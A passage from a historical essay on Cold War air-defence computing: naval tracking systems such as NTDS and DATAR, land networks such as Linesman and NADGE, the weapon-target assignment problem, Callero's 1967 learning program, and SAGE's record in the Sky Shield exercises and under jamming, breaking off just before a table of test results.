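From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, navies and other countries built systems that did much the same work as SAGE but put the computers in different places. Each SAGE computer filled a floor of a building, which was acceptable for an air force defending a continent from fixed sites. Navies had to fit their equipment into moving ships that an enemy could sink one at a time. On land, other countries had smaller budgets or, in the Soviet case, longer borders.

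### Plotting fails at sea

Boslaugh, a retired captain, worked in the office that developed the US Navy's first computerised air defence system. His *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO* describes how the Navy tracked aircraft until the 1950s. Each ship in a task force watched one wedge of the sky. Sailors marked aircraft in grease pencil on clear plastic, writing backwards so that officers on the other side could read it, and reported the aircraft's tracks to the other ships by voice radio.

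In 1948 the Royal Navy tested a similar organisation against jets that approached from several directions and heights at once. The plotting teams could handle about twelve raids, but above twenty the defence broke down, however many people worked on it. An Australian account that Boslaugh quotes suggests why. An experienced radar operator could call out about twelve positions a minute. At that rate, the plotters would get a new position for each of twelve raids every minute, but with twenty raids they would wait 100 seconds, long enough for a 600 mph jet to fly almost 17 miles. Extra operators could call out more positions, but the plotters still had to combine them all in one picture.

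The US Navy's own exercises in 1950 went no better. Its ships recorded only three-quarters of the attackers, and officers assigned guns or fighters to only about three-quarters of those. Even if every assigned weapon had destroyed its target, 44% of the attackers would have got through. The Navy kept the results secret.

### Britain's analogue system

In 1951 the Royal Navy ordered the Comprehensive Display System (CDS) from the electronics firm Elliott Brothers. Michigan's engineers based ADIS, SAGE's rival, on this design. After marking an echo on the radar screen, an operator set switches for the track's identity, its rough height, the number of aircraft (one, a few or many) and whether a weapon was already engaging it. Displays elsewhere in the ship could show all the tracks or only a chosen kind, so nobody had to copy them from one board to another. People still found the aircraft, identified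 them and chose the weapons.

CDS could hold 96 tracks. Boslaugh reports that one operator could keep only two of them up to date, so a full load would need 48 operators. Naval Gazing's *Information, Communication and Naval Warfare Part 3* (2019) explains that the prototype could not move a track forward by itself, while operators of the production version had to correct a track only when the aircraft changed course. This difference may be why the experiments behind ADIS gave about ten tracks per operator.

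The carrier HMS *Victorious* began sea trials in 1957. The evaluators found CDS better than manual plotting, and the Royal Navy ordered five more sets. The carrier's long-range radar was too big for its escorting destroyers, so the carrier sent them its radar tracks over a digital radio link. A destroyer's crew could then follow aircraft beyond the range of their own radar, as long as the carrier kept transmitting.

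The US Navy bought a British CDS set and found that its moving parts were unreliable and its settings drifted with temperature. A version for the 200 tracks the Americans wanted would have been too heavy and too expensive. An analogue system needs another set of parts for every extra track, whereas a digital one needs only a little more memory. *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System* (Graf, 1964) reports that the British experience showed an analogue system for hundreds of targets would cost vastly more than a digital one. The Navy still bought 20 sets of an all-electronic analogue version as a stopgap.

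### Canada's DATAR

The Royal Canadian Navy chose digital computers from the start. In April 1948 Lieutenant James Belyea proposed the Digital Automated Tracking and Resolving system, or DATAR, according to the York University Computer Museum's *DATAR Archive*. During the war Canada had supplied almost half the escorts for Atlantic convoys, but British or American officers had usually been in command. The Canadians hoped having the best picture of the battle would win them command in future. DATAR therefore tracked ships and submarines as well as aircraft.

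DATAR operators entered radar and sonar contacts with a trackball, which in one prototype was a five-pin bowling ball. Each ship's computer stored the tracks and exchanged them with the other ships' computers by digital radio. The system could follow 64 targets in a square 80 nautical miles across, to the nearest 40 yards. At that precision, each side of the square had about 4,050 steps, so twelve binary digits, which can represent 4,096 values, were enough for each coordinate.

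In the autumn of 1953, two minesweepers on Lake Ontario and a shore station standing in for a third ship successfully demonstrated the system, almost five years before SAGE began operation. But each computer had about 3,800 vacuum tubes, which overheated, and the equipment filled most of the rear half of a minesweeper.

Naval Gazing gives several reasons why Canada's DATAR project ended, including a fire that destroyed one of the two shipboard sets and the government's refusal to pay for a version with transistors. The historian John Vardalas, whom Boslaugh cites, found no record of a fire and concluded that Canada could not afford to continue after 1956. Both explanations involve money, so the fire may not matter much. Graf is wrong that DATAR never got beyond planning. Stanley Knights, one of its leading engineers, went on to advise the Americans.

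### A computer in every large ship

In 1954 the US Defense Department commissioned Project Lamplight, a study that looked at, among other things, how to extend SAGE's methods to ships. The Navy's project officer, Commander Irvin McNally, had seen SAGE's computers and realised that one that large would need its own ship. Researchers at the University of Illinois had proposed such a "master ship" in Project Cornfield. It would process every other ship's radar data and send back the results. Boslaugh explains in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System* that McNally expected an enemy to attack that ship first, and that losing it would leave the whole force blind.

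McNally wanted a computer in each large warship, and calculated that transistors could make it about the size of a big refrigerator. Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist who had worked on SAGE, told him that one of them had to be wrong, but endorsed the proposal. In 1955 McNally and Commander Edward Svendsen, who had been in charge of building codebreaking computers, wrote the requirements for what became the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS).

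The Navy specified at least two computers for each ship. They would normally all work at once, and if one failed, the rest would carry on with reduced capability. A missile frigate had two and a carrier had three, all of the same model, so the Navy had only one computer to design and test. Sailors picked out aircraft on radar screens and entered their positions by hand. The computers updated the tracks, ranked the threats, recommended a weapon for each, and calculated steering orders for fighters, but they could not fire any weapons.

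### Making one picture from several ships

To share a track, a ship's computer added the radar's measured distance and bearing to the ship's own position and broadcast the result. One ship controlled the radio network and called on the others in turn. Each computer displayed the tracks it received alongside its own, without anyone reading them aloud.

Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* describes how engineers checked the data link in 1958. The computer ashore sent a message to a research ship, where a box of circuits changed every 1 to 0 and every 0 to 1 and sent the result back. The computer then added the two versions. A perfect exchange gave all ones, so any zero revealed an error. Admiral Lord Mountbatten, who preferred a British design, watched a test that produced far too many zeros and blamed the American method. That night the engineers found that most of the errors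 came from two of the 30 positions in each word, which pointed to two badly tuned components. Britain and Canada later adopted the American format, which became NATO's Link 11.

In the sea trials that began in October 1961, the screens sometimes seemed to show more tracks than there were aircraft. Ships worked out their positions from their speed and heading since the last accurate fix, and the errors grew through the day. If a ship was three miles west of where its computer placed it, every track it sent was three miles too far east. The crew of another ship would then see an echo with no track on it and start a new track, so some aircraft ended up with three.

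SAGE had produced similar duplicates because of inaccurate radar locations, but its radars didn't move. The Navy's programmers wrote a routine, which the project office called "gridlock", that used the ships' radars to measure their positions relative to each other. If the controlling ship's radar showed a frigate 20 miles due north, but the frigate's reported position was 20 miles north and three miles east, the frigate's computer shifted its position three miles west. This removed the extra tracks.

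### "No damned computer"

In 1962 several officers who were about to command new missile frigates came to the NTDS project office and said that no damned computer was going to tell them what to do or fire their nuclear missiles. They said they would go to sea with the system switched off. Boslaugh estimates that 95 per cent of senior officers opposed NTDS, but he cites no survey and, as a member of the project, may have remembered the opposition as larger than it was.

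Some of the objections were practical. Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* recounts a briefing for the Pacific Fleet's staff in May 1961. The staff had heard that equipment with so many parts would break down within minutes, that NTDS ships could not work with ordinary ones, and that crews would be helpless if the computers failed. Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh replied that the test equipment had rarely failed, and that the ships would keep their voice radios and plotting boards.

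Senior officers who tried the system at sea were also uneasy because the computer had recommended a weapon by the time they had taken a finger off the button, and they felt they were handing over their judgement. Lieutenant Commander Chandler Swallow, who ran the operational trials, thought they would have been happier if it had taken longer. He kept reminding them that they could reject the recommendation, or add information and ask again. But an officer who did so for each of twenty raids would have lost much of the speed that justified having the computer.

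The trials gave both sides evidence. The computers ran for an average of 1,500 hours between failures, against a target of 200, but the programs crashed at least once a day. On the carrier *Oriskany*, a wrong instruction occasionally set one computer's clock to zero, which stopped all three computers. This happened several times during simulated mass attacks. Spare computers protected the ship against broken parts but not against a mistake in the program.

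Swallow reported that when NTDS worked, it was about ten times as fast and accurate as manual plotting. He and the admiral in charge of the testing organisation had worked for the office that sponsored NTDS, so neither was neutral, though they reported the crashes. The Navy gave NTDS full approval in March 1963, after programmers had spent months correcting the faults.

The Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) reached the fleet because the Navy's leaders insisted on it. Boslaugh thought a captain who refused to use it would probably have lost command of the ship. Many opponents did not know how badly manual plotting had failed, because the exercise results were still secret. At the 1961 briefing, Stoutenburgh told the staff that their large ships had no chance against a massed Soviet air attack. He expected an angry response, but one officer quietly asked when the ships would get NTDS.

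Experience off Vietnam probably made a stronger case for the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) than any briefing. American ships there had to track all air traffic over the Gulf of Tonkin, usually about 100 aircraft and sometimes more than 300. Boslaugh writes in *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat* that the first cruisers to try this with manual plotting were overwhelmed. In June 1966 the cruiser *Chicago* succeeded using NTDS, and from then on the Navy sent only ships that had the system.

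NTDS ships could also track only a limited number of aircraft. A frigate's six trackers could each follow about five accurately, or 30 in all, so several ships divided the traffic between them at busy times. In 1967 the frigate *Belknap* tried equipment that fed aircraft's IFF replies straight into the computer. Most aircraft in the area were friendly, so this gave the trackers more time to look for hostile ones.

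By then the Navy had also begun to move the missile firing key to an NTDS control panel, starting with the frigate *Wainwright*. The change cut 7,000 pounds of equipment and two crew members from each ship, but a person still had to operate the key.

### Four systems on land

Britain's air defence system, Linesman, was highly centralised. The Royal Air Force planned it around 1960 and brought it into full service in 1974. Radar stations, mainly on the east coast, sent their data to one building at West Drayton, near Heathrow Airport, where computers maintained the air picture and helped controllers direct fighters. Officers identified aircraft and decided whether to intercept them.

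The building stood above ground with little protection against bombs. When the RAF planned it, the government expected any major war to become nuclear almost at once, so there seemed little point in preparing for a long air battle. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that allowed for a period of conventional fighting. During that period, an enemy could have disabled much of the system by bombing West Drayton or cutting its communications. The RAF gave some control back to the radar stations as a precaution, and in the 1980s it began replacing Linesman with a more dispersed network.

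Sweden was neutral, so it had to plan to fight alone. Its STRIL 60 system, which came into use in the 1960s, had its main control centres in underground shelters. Computers there processed tracks and calculated interceptions, and a data link sent steering instructions to Draken fighters. Controllers chose the targets, and pilots carried out the attacks. Smaller radar centres could also direct fighters. STRIL 60 never faced an attack, and parts of it remained in use into the 1990s.

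NATO had to connect the radars of many member countries. In 1966 it gave the contract for the NATO Air Defence Ground Environment (NADGE) to a group of companies led by the American firm Hughes, which completed the system in the early 1970s. NADGE linked more than 80 sites from northern Norway to eastern Turkey. Computers at many of them processed tracks, exchanged them with neighbouring sites and calculated interceptions, while officers identified aircraft and assigned weapons. NADGE never faced an attack either. Its ground radars could not detect low-flying aircraft at long range, which was one reason NATO later bought radar aircraft.

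The Soviet Union introduced the Vozdukh-1 ("Air") system around 1960. It passed radar data to command posts and calculated how fighters could reach their targets. A radio link called Lazur then sent the course, speed and height to instruments in the cockpit. Ground commanders chose the target and the fighter, and the pilot flew the aircraft and fired.

The equipment is better documented than its performance. There is little reliable public evidence of how many targets a Vozdukh command post could handle in practice, how often its interceptions succeeded, or how well the radio link resisted jamming. Even less is available in English about air defence on Soviet ships. When a reader asked about it, Naval Gazing replied that the main source for its series, Norman Friedman's *Network-Centric Warfare*, had nothing on the subject.

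### Where to put the computers, and who could fire

| System | Main computers | After the loss of a main site or ship | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | One large center per sector | Neighbouring centers, and later backup sites, took over some of the work | Officers at the center |
| CDS | Analogue equipment in each ship fitted with it | Other ships lost its tracks but kept their own radars | Ship's officers |
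| DATAR | One in each ship | Other ships could continue | Ship's officers (trials only) |
| NTDS | Two or more in each ship | Other ships continued with a shared picture | Ship's officers |
| Linesman | One main centre | Radar stations took over limited local control | RAF officers |
| STRIL 60 | Several underground centres | Smaller centres could direct fighters | Swedish air force officers |
| NADGE | Many linked sites | Neighbouring sites could cover part of the gap | Officers under NATO and national rules |
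| Vozdukh | Many command posts | Little public evidence | Ground commanders |

A single centre made it easier to keep the air picture consistent, because one set of computers compared all the reports. Separate computers could disagree about where an aircraft was or how many there were, so the US Navy needed a process called gridlock to reconcile them. But a naval group could lose any one ship and keep fighting. Linesman's planners accepted the risk of depending on a single centre, which made sense only as long as they were right about what kind of war to expect.

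Distributing the computers did not always distribute the authority to fire. A frigate's captain had a computer, missiles and a firing key aboard, and could use them if the radio link failed. Soviet interceptor pilots depended much more on the ground. The pilot who shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing all 269 people on board, was following orders from the ground. Transcripts Russia released a decade later show that officers there discussed whether the aircraft might be civilian before their commander ordered the attack.

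## How were weapons matched to targets by algorithm?

On ships with NTDS, the computer recommended a weapon for each raid, and an officer accepted or rejected the recommendation. The US Army had to make the same choice on land for the guided missiles it placed around American cities in the 1950s. Within a decade, mathematicians had expressed the choice as an equation, and a doctoral student had written a program that learned to choose.

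### Too many missiles for the first bomber

*Vigilant and Invincible* (Moeller, 1995) reports that the Army's Nike missiles eventually occupied more than 240 sites in the United States, with nearly 45,000 soldiers to operate them. Air Force fighters would attack enemy bombers first, and the Nike batteries would fire at any that got through. Each battery had its own radars, computer and launchers, so it could shoot down an aircraft without help, but its crew could not tell what neighbouring batteries were shooting at.

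Ed Thelen, who helped install a Nike battery on the Chicago waterfront in 1955, presumed that every area commander dreaded that all the batteries would destroy the lead aircraft several times over while the rest flew past. He remembered almost no coordination before he left the Army in early 1957. The battery commanders were "competitive, not cooperative", and the radar at the Air Force station supposed to direct them rarely showed the same aircraft as theirs.

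Batteries would waste missiles even if they chose their targets at random. If 24 batteries face 24 bombers, the chance that one battery ignores a particular bomber is 23/24, and the chance that all 24 ignore it is (23/24)²⁴, or 0.36. On average, nearly nine bombers would have nobody firing at them, and the number would be higher if every commander preferred the nearest aircraft.

The Army's control system, Missile Master, went into service in 1957 and eventually had ten sites. *Air Defense Artillery Control Systems*, a chapter of a 1966 Army handbook, gives its capacity as 24 batteries and about 50 targets. Soldiers at two consoles picked out aircraft and passed them to six tracking consoles, while two more operators measured height. The system stored the tracks in a shared memory, along with tracks from SAGE, and sent them to the batteries by data link.

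Three officers called tactical monitors each controlled eight batteries. Their screens showed which aircraft each battery was tracking, so they could see when two batteries had chosen the same one, and they could send commands to either battery. Another officer, the "friendly protector", had a HOLD FIRE button for every battery and pressed it if that battery was tracking a friendly aircraft. The commander's own console could only change whether the batteries received friendly tracks, hostile tracks or both, and could not send them direct commands.

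Friendly pilots were still in danger despite HOLD FIRE. Jim Carlile, who worked at the SAGE center at Truax Field in Wisconsin, told Thelen that Nike batteries were to engage at maximum range regardless of who else was in the area, including American interceptors. During exercises, some fighter pilots were reluctant to break off chases towards the batteries until Carlile's colleagues explained the rules and the warhead to them. Even a missile correctly aimed at a bomber put a pilot close behind it at risk.

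FAS's *AN/FSG-1 Missile Master* describes the system as labour-intensive despite its automation. It also ended up with more capacity than it needed, because the longer-range Nike Hercules missile let the Army defend an area with fewer batteries. For armies in the field, a mobile system called Missile Monitor could direct more than 30 firing units against more than 150 targets. Its commanders could choose a mode in which group headquarters sent the target assignments, or either of two in which each battalion did.

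### ATABE

To assign a battery to a bomber, an officer had to know whether and when the battery could reach it. Command-post staff had worked this out with a circular slide rule nicknamed the "whiz wheel". The Automatic Target and Battery Evaluation model (ATABE) did the same job by computer in SAGE and Missile Master.

The program used the bomber's track and the position and performance of the available weapons to predict interception points. Suppose a battery's missiles have a range of 75 miles and a bomber's path passes 45 miles to one side of the battery. By Pythagoras, 2 × √(75² − 45²), or 120 miles, of that path is within range. A 600 mph bomber flies that distance in 12 minutes, and the missile has to reach it within that time. With 24 batteries and 50 targets, there are 1,200 pairs of battery and target to check. At ten seconds each, one person with a slide rule would need more than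 three hours.

A joint test force at Stewart Air Force Base in New York tested the model against live aircraft. Bombers from Strategic Air Command and aircraft from Air Defense Command flew mock attacks into the defended sectors, and the computers processed the resulting radar tracks. In December 1961, the Air Force still planned to use data from the second and third phases of these tests to validate the model, although Missile Master had been in service for several years. The flights could show whether the predicted interception points were right for real, imperfect tracks, but not how often a missile would destroy its target, because the tests involved no missile launches.

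ATABE's results were advisory. *Air Defense Artillery Control Systems* describes people sending the commands and does not mention the model. A tactical monitor could choose a battery other than the recommended one, and the friendly protector could stop the battery from firing. The battery's own control officer then directed the engagement.

### Manne's equation

Knowing which batteries can reach which bombers does not settle which pairs to choose. The economist Alan Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, gave this choice a mathematical form. It is now called the weapon-target assignment problem, and its usual statement is to minimise

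expected loss = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of target *j*, which in air defence means the harm it will do if it survives. The probability that weapon *i* kills target *j* is pᵢⱼ. The decision variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon *i* goes to target *j* and 0 if not. For each target, the formula multiplies together the chances that each weapon sent at it will miss (Π), then multiplies the result by the target's value. It adds these products over all the targets (Σ). No weapon can go to more than one target, so for each weapon the x's add up to at most 1.

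Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 6. Weapon 1 kills A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7. Weapon 2 kills A with probability 0.6 and B with probability only 0.2. If both weapons fire, there are four possible plans:

| Plan | Expected loss if B is worth 6 | Expected loss if B is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at A, 2 at B | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 at B, 2 at A | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8 | 4.9 |
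| Both at A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 = 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Both at B | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 11.4 | 10.7 |

An officer in a hurry would probably take the best single shot first by assigning weapon 1 to A, which reduces the expected loss by 8. Weapon 2 can then save only 1.2, whichever target it is assigned to, and the total expected loss is 6.8. Assigning weapon 1 to B instead saves only 4.2, but it leaves weapon 2 a target it can hit, and the total falls to 5.8.

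If B is worth 3, the best plan sends both weapons at A and leaves B unopposed. That remains the best plan until B is worth about 4.6, above which the better weapon goes to B.

The kill probabilities matter in the same way. If weapon 2's true chance of destroying A is 0.45 instead of 0.6, the plan that seemed best loses 7.3, and the hurried officer's plan, which loses 6.8, is better. The formula also assumes that shots fail independently. Two weapons that each have a 0.8 chance of destroying a target leave it a 0.04 chance of survival, but if a single jammer makes them always fail together, that chance is 0.2.

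Whoever enters the values and probabilities has therefore largely made the decision before any aircraft appears. An officer who sees only the recommended pairs can reject them, but cannot tell whether B went undefended because it was out of reach or because somebody had rated it at 4.5.

### Twenty weapons against twenty targets

Manne noticed that the problem resembles the simpler one of assigning people to jobs, where each person has a fixed score for each job and there are efficient ways to find the highest total. A weapon's score, however, depends on where the other weapons are sent. Weapon 2 saves 6 if it alone goes to A, but only 1.2 if weapon 1 goes there too. Manne showed that linear programming, a standard method for problems in which every choice adds a fixed amount to the total, would still usually give a close approximation.

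Some special cases have exact solutions. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) solves one in which only the number of targets destroyed matters. If all the weapons are identical, taking the best single shot each time gives the best overall plan, because no weapon has a better use than any other. The hurried officer in the example went wrong only because weapon 1 could do something that weapon 2 could not.

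When the weapons differ, the number of possible plans quickly becomes too large to check them all. Two weapons and two targets allow four plans, while twenty of each allow 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. A computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to try them all. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and a quick method for one would work for thousands of others. Half a century after Manne's work, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets.

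Some methods can rule out most plans without checking them, and exact algorithms for the problem now exist. But an air defence computer has to produce a plan before the targets arrive. Mobility Engineering's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a summary of a dissertation by the Air Force captain Alexander Kline, explains that most methods therefore look for a nearly best answer quickly, using heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work well but are not guaranteed to.

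Manne's version also covers only one exchange of fire. In a real attack the defender can often shoot, look at the result and shoot again. If each missile has a 0.75 chance of a kill, firing two at once leaves the target a 1 in 16 chance of surviving. Firing the second only if the first misses leaves the same chance, but uses 1.25 missiles on average instead of 2. The defender also has to decide how many missiles to keep for later attackers without knowing how many will come.

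### Stanford AI Memo 58

*An Adaptive Command and Control System Utilizing Heuristic Learning Processes* (Callero, 1967), issued as Memo 58 of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project, dealt with defence against ballistic missiles. The US Air Force paid for Monti Callero's studies at Stanford, and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for part of the research. He argued that a person could not keep up with a ballistic missile attack, so a program would have to allocate the defender's missiles. The central difficulty was keeping missiles in reserve.

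The Cornfield simulation at Illinois had already assigned weapons without an operator, in raids of up to 57 targets over 50 minutes. Callero wanted a program that would improve with practice. He took the idea from Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which scored each board position by a weighted sum of its features and adjusted the weights as it played.

Callero's program divided an attack into short periods. For each period, it listed the permitted ways to assign defensive missiles to the attackers in range, scored them, and chose the one with the lowest score. The score was a weighted sum of 19 features that measured how much an assignment would weaken the defence. These included the number of attack routes left uncovered, the number of launch sites that had used up their missiles, and the expected damage from attackers that the defence would not have another chance to hit. The program could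 also look ahead by simulating one more attacker on each plausible route and scoring an assignment by the worst result.

Even this small version of the problem could produce too many combinations for the computer to handle. Twelve attackers with four possible shots at each give 4¹², or 16.8 million. If the attackers could be divided into groups so that no launch site could reach more than one group, the program could treat each group separately. Four groups of three then gave only 256 combinations in total. This method might miss the best answer, because the groups still shared the same network of attack routes.

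To train the program, Callero compared its choice with a "key" assignment, the one it should have made. If the two differed, Callero's rule raised the weights of the features on which the key scored better and lowered the others. Suppose there are two features, both with a weight of 1. One assignment scores 4 and 1 on them, a total of 5, and the key scores 2 and 4, a total of 6. The program picks the lower total, so it wrongly chooses the first. With a step size of 0.1, each correction multiplies the first weight by 1.1 and the second by 0.925. After three corrections the totals are 6.12 and 5.83, and the program picks the key.

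The program needed correct answers to learn from, and at first Callero let it generate its own. It looked one period further into the simulated attack and treated the decision it would have made with that extra information as the correct one. This failed when the weights were still poor, because the bad scoring rule also produced bad answers, which the program then learned from. The weights fluctuated, and the program's performance got worse.

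Callero then reset the weights to 1 and replaced a single large attack with six smaller ones. He used one to teach the program to keep its stocks balanced, another to teach it to cover the attack routes, and a third to teach it to accept a small loss to avoid a larger one. The other three covered the middle of an attack and two kinds of final phase. After the third recorded set of weights, he also supplied the answer keys by hand. He had already noted the drawback that the program could do no better than the person who wrote the answers. He also had no experts to consult, because nobody had ever fought off a missile attack.

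For the main test, 56 missiles attacked 17 places, with up to 160 points of value at risk. Callero compared the program with a rule he called "whites of their eyes", which fires whenever it can. In this version of the test, every defensive missile that fired destroyed its target:

| Method | Points lost | Places hit |
|---|---|---|
| Fire whenever possible | 60 | 6 |
| Program with its starting weights | 40 | 4 |
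| After 5 training cycles | 50 | 5 |
| After 11 cycles | 40 | 4 |
| After 19 to 73 cycles | 30 | 3 |
| After 86 or more cycles | 20 | 2 |

The program's final loss was a third of the loss under the simple rule, which Callero considered close to the best possible result. The program lost two places. Nine missiles attacked one of them, and the defence had only eight chances to stop them. The other fell to the last missile of the attack, which Callero had aimed through a gap he expected to appear.

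Half of the improvement, however, came before any training. Scoring assignments by their effect on the whole defence, with every feature weighted equally, cut the loss from 60 to 40. Some of the rest came from Callero's redesign of the program. The early version would use up the missiles on an attack route until only one remained, because none of its features measured the danger before then. He added features that measured it earlier, and the loss fell to 30 in the next test. By then he was also writing the keys, so the table cannot be used to separate what the program learned from what he contributed.

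Callero also ran the attack with a kill probability of 0.75 for the missiles that defended wide areas and 0.95 for those that defended a single place. Losses rose and fell from one run to the next, though he still saw a steady improvement. He made only eleven such runs, over seven versions of the defence, and chance could easily explain differences of the size he was looking for. If each of 56 attackers has a 1 in 16 chance of getting through, an average of 3.5 will do so, and the number will typically vary by about two. Two more places hit would raise the losses by 20 points, as much as all the training had reduced them.

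Callero listed many simplifications. The program received the result of each shot at once, the tracks it was given had already been cleared of decoys, and the enemy never ran out of missiles. Finally, he noted that the weights would have to be trained in simulations, since no country was likely to get practice at nuclear war. The program's performance would therefore depend heavily on how closely the real attack resembled the simulated ones. He suggested that the program could keep learning during the attack by reviewing its earlier choices. It would again have had to find its own keys, a method that had failed with poor weights, though he had found that it worked for small adjustments once the weights were good.

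In Callero's system, people would keep command authority, but the computer would give most of the orders. Officers could exclude places from defence or tell launch sites to hold their fire. They could also set a minimum value, and the program would let through any missile aimed at a place worth less. Callero saw this as a way to carry out a "high level policy" of sacrificing some places for the general good. The values could change during a war. A base for retaliatory missiles would lose much of its value once it had launched them. A government that wanted to limit deaths would raise the value of its cities.

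In the experiments, Callero gave most places a value of 10. With its later weights, the program saved a strategic site that it had lost in every earlier test. It still lost two places, both population centres with the same value as that site.

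## Would SAGE have stopped an attack?

No Soviet bomber ever attacked North America, so the evidence about SAGE comes from exercises, jamming tests and the memories of people who built or ran it. It suggests that the system would have shot down some of the bombers in a large raid but let most through. How many got through would have depended heavily on how low the bombers flew and how well they jammed the radars.

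### Sky Shield

Between 1960 and 1962 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that oversaw SAGE, held three exercises called Sky Shield. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, played the enemy. Both countries grounded civil aircraft for several hours each time, which let the bombers jam radars without endangering airliners.

Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes all three exercises. In September 1960, 310 bombers attacked at high and low altitude, and about 360 interceptors flew 1,129 sorties against them. The second exercise, on 14 October 1961, lasted twelve hours. B-47s came in low, dropping chaff, while B-52s flew over central Canada at 35,000 to 42,000 feet and then split up to head for the north-east, the Midwest and the Pacific coast. Other bombers approached from the Atlantic, some of them only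 1,000 feet above the water. The Royal Air Force contributed eight Vulcans, which flew at 56,000 feet. A fighter found the first, and the other seven landed in Newfoundland without being intercepted. The third exercise, in September 1962, also tested how quickly controllers could clear the sky of civil aircraft, using 319 small jets in their place.

Popravak writes in *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961* that the second exercise set about 250 bombers against about 1,800 fighters and 270 missile batteries. He says the defenders flew nearly 6,000 sorties, but the magazine's figures imply about 1,700.

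NORAD kept the results secret, and the US government released most of them only in 1997. Nearly half of the low-level flights had escaped detection. Of the flights that radar detected, 40 per cent later escaped tracking by changing height or formation. If both rates applied to the low-flying bombers, the defenders kept track of only about 30 per cent of them. Overall, the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the attackers. SAGE tracked aircraft for less than a third of the distance they flew within radar coverage. Chaff forced its crews back to manual tracking, and they found some bombers only when the aircraft were well within range of their targets.

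Sky Shield's interception rate of a quarter was little better than the 20 per cent that Lincoln's scientists had expected of the old defences in 1952, and far below the 60 to 70 per cent they had thought possible. In a secret 1963 study of jamming, NORAD estimated that the Soviet Union could put about 200 bombers over North America in a first attack. At the Sky Shield rate, about 150 of them would have got through.

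The exercises were in some ways too easy for the defenders, who knew the date weeks ahead and lost no radars or direction centers to nuclear weapons. "Low altitude" meant anything below 5,000 feet, although NORAD accepted that a real enemy would fly lower. SAC's jammers, designed for Soviet radars, did not cover all of NORAD's frequencies.

General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, thought the score meant little. He said that safety restrictions and the lack of simulated battle damage had distorted many of the results, and that the bombers had come to give his crews practice. Some of those restrictions probably made interception harder. But the lack of simulated damage favoured the defenders, so the true interception rate could well have been below a quarter.

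The attackers learned from the exercises too. Johnson (2025) reports in *Operation Sky Shield* that SAC had still been using high-altitude, Second World War-style formations. Sky Shield exposed their weakness, and SAC switched to single bombers at low level and gave up plans for new high-altitude designs. SAC had other reasons to do so, since a Soviet missile had shot down a high-flying American spy plane in May 1960. The switch still suggests that the defences were dangerous to bombers flying high in formation, but Soviet crews could have changed their tactics in the same way.

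### Exercises with a 99 per cent score

Gary Odle, a weapons controller at the Duluth direction center in the 1970s, remembered very different results. In *Stories about SAGE* he recalls annual exercises called Snowtime, in which the bombers "always came in high and slow" through the middle of the radar coverage and avoided its gaps. The crews scored about 99 per cent, and their commanders praised them. Odle thought the whole thing was a sham and left the Air Force in 1979.

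Joe Romito, who served with the Army's Nike missiles around San Francisco from 1968 to 1970, replied that Snowtime's main purpose had been to test the Army's weapons. In his exercises SAC jammed as hard as it could, and the Nike units usually stopped a third of the attackers at best.

Both men may be right, since they served in different decades and at different places. If so, the score depended mainly on the attackers' instructions. Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, said in the 1998 lecture by Earnest and colleagues that many of the tests had been "fudged" to make SAGE appear to work. His claim fits Odle's experience but not Sky Shield, whose results were embarrassing enough for NORAD to keep them secret.

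### What jamming did to automatic radar

A jammer transmits radio noise on the radar's frequency to hide the echo. It has an advantage at long range because its signal travels only one way, while the radar's must travel out and back. The noise weakens with the square of the distance and the echo with the fourth power, so when a bomber halves its distance, the echo grows sixteen times stronger and the noise only four times. The echo eventually becomes strong enough to detect, but the defender has less time to respond. If jamming cuts a radar's range from 200 miles to 50, the warning of a 600 mph bomber falls from 20 minutes to five.

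A spot jammer puts all its power on one frequency, so a radar operator can escape it by changing to another. A barrage jammer covers a whole band at once, so changing frequency within the band does not help, but the noise at any one frequency is much weaker. One of the bands that SAGE's search radars used was 150 megahertz wide, so a 1,000-watt barrage across it put less than seven watts into each megahertz.

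Jamming caused extra trouble when a machine read the radar. If jamming raised the share of pulses on which noise crosses the threshold from 8 to 20 per cent, the eight-in-sixteen rule of the early 1950s would give a false target about once in 140 tries instead of once in 100,000. Engineers could prevent this by raising the threshold, but the equipment would then miss weak echoes from real aircraft. SAGE's radars had to work this way because false targets would otherwise have flooded the computer, according to *Jamming comments* (2015) by John Wright, a former countermeasures officer at two direction centers.

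NORAD traced the problem to before SAGE opened. In October 1956 and January 1957, SAC bombers with new jammers flew through the defended areas, dropping chaff at random. They completely jammed radars and made it almost impossible for controllers to guide fighters. Tests in 1958 showed that modified radars could cope much better, but money and equipment came slowly. By the end of 1962 the Air Force had modified 25 of the 135 height-finding radars on its list and none of the 124 small radars that filled the gaps at low altitude.

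Training was another weakness. After a bomber and a fighter collided in February 1958, SAC and the air defence forces held no joint jamming exercises for months. In March 1959 General Earle Partridge, then NORAD's commander, warned that with such poor training the defences could achieve no more than half their effectiveness in an emergency.

The best test of SAGE under jamming was Deep River, the third phase of the trials that linked it with the Army's Missile Master. In 1961 and 1962 SAC flew twelve missions of 30 to 40 aircraft each, and the testers judged how well SAGE kept track of bombers at high altitude:

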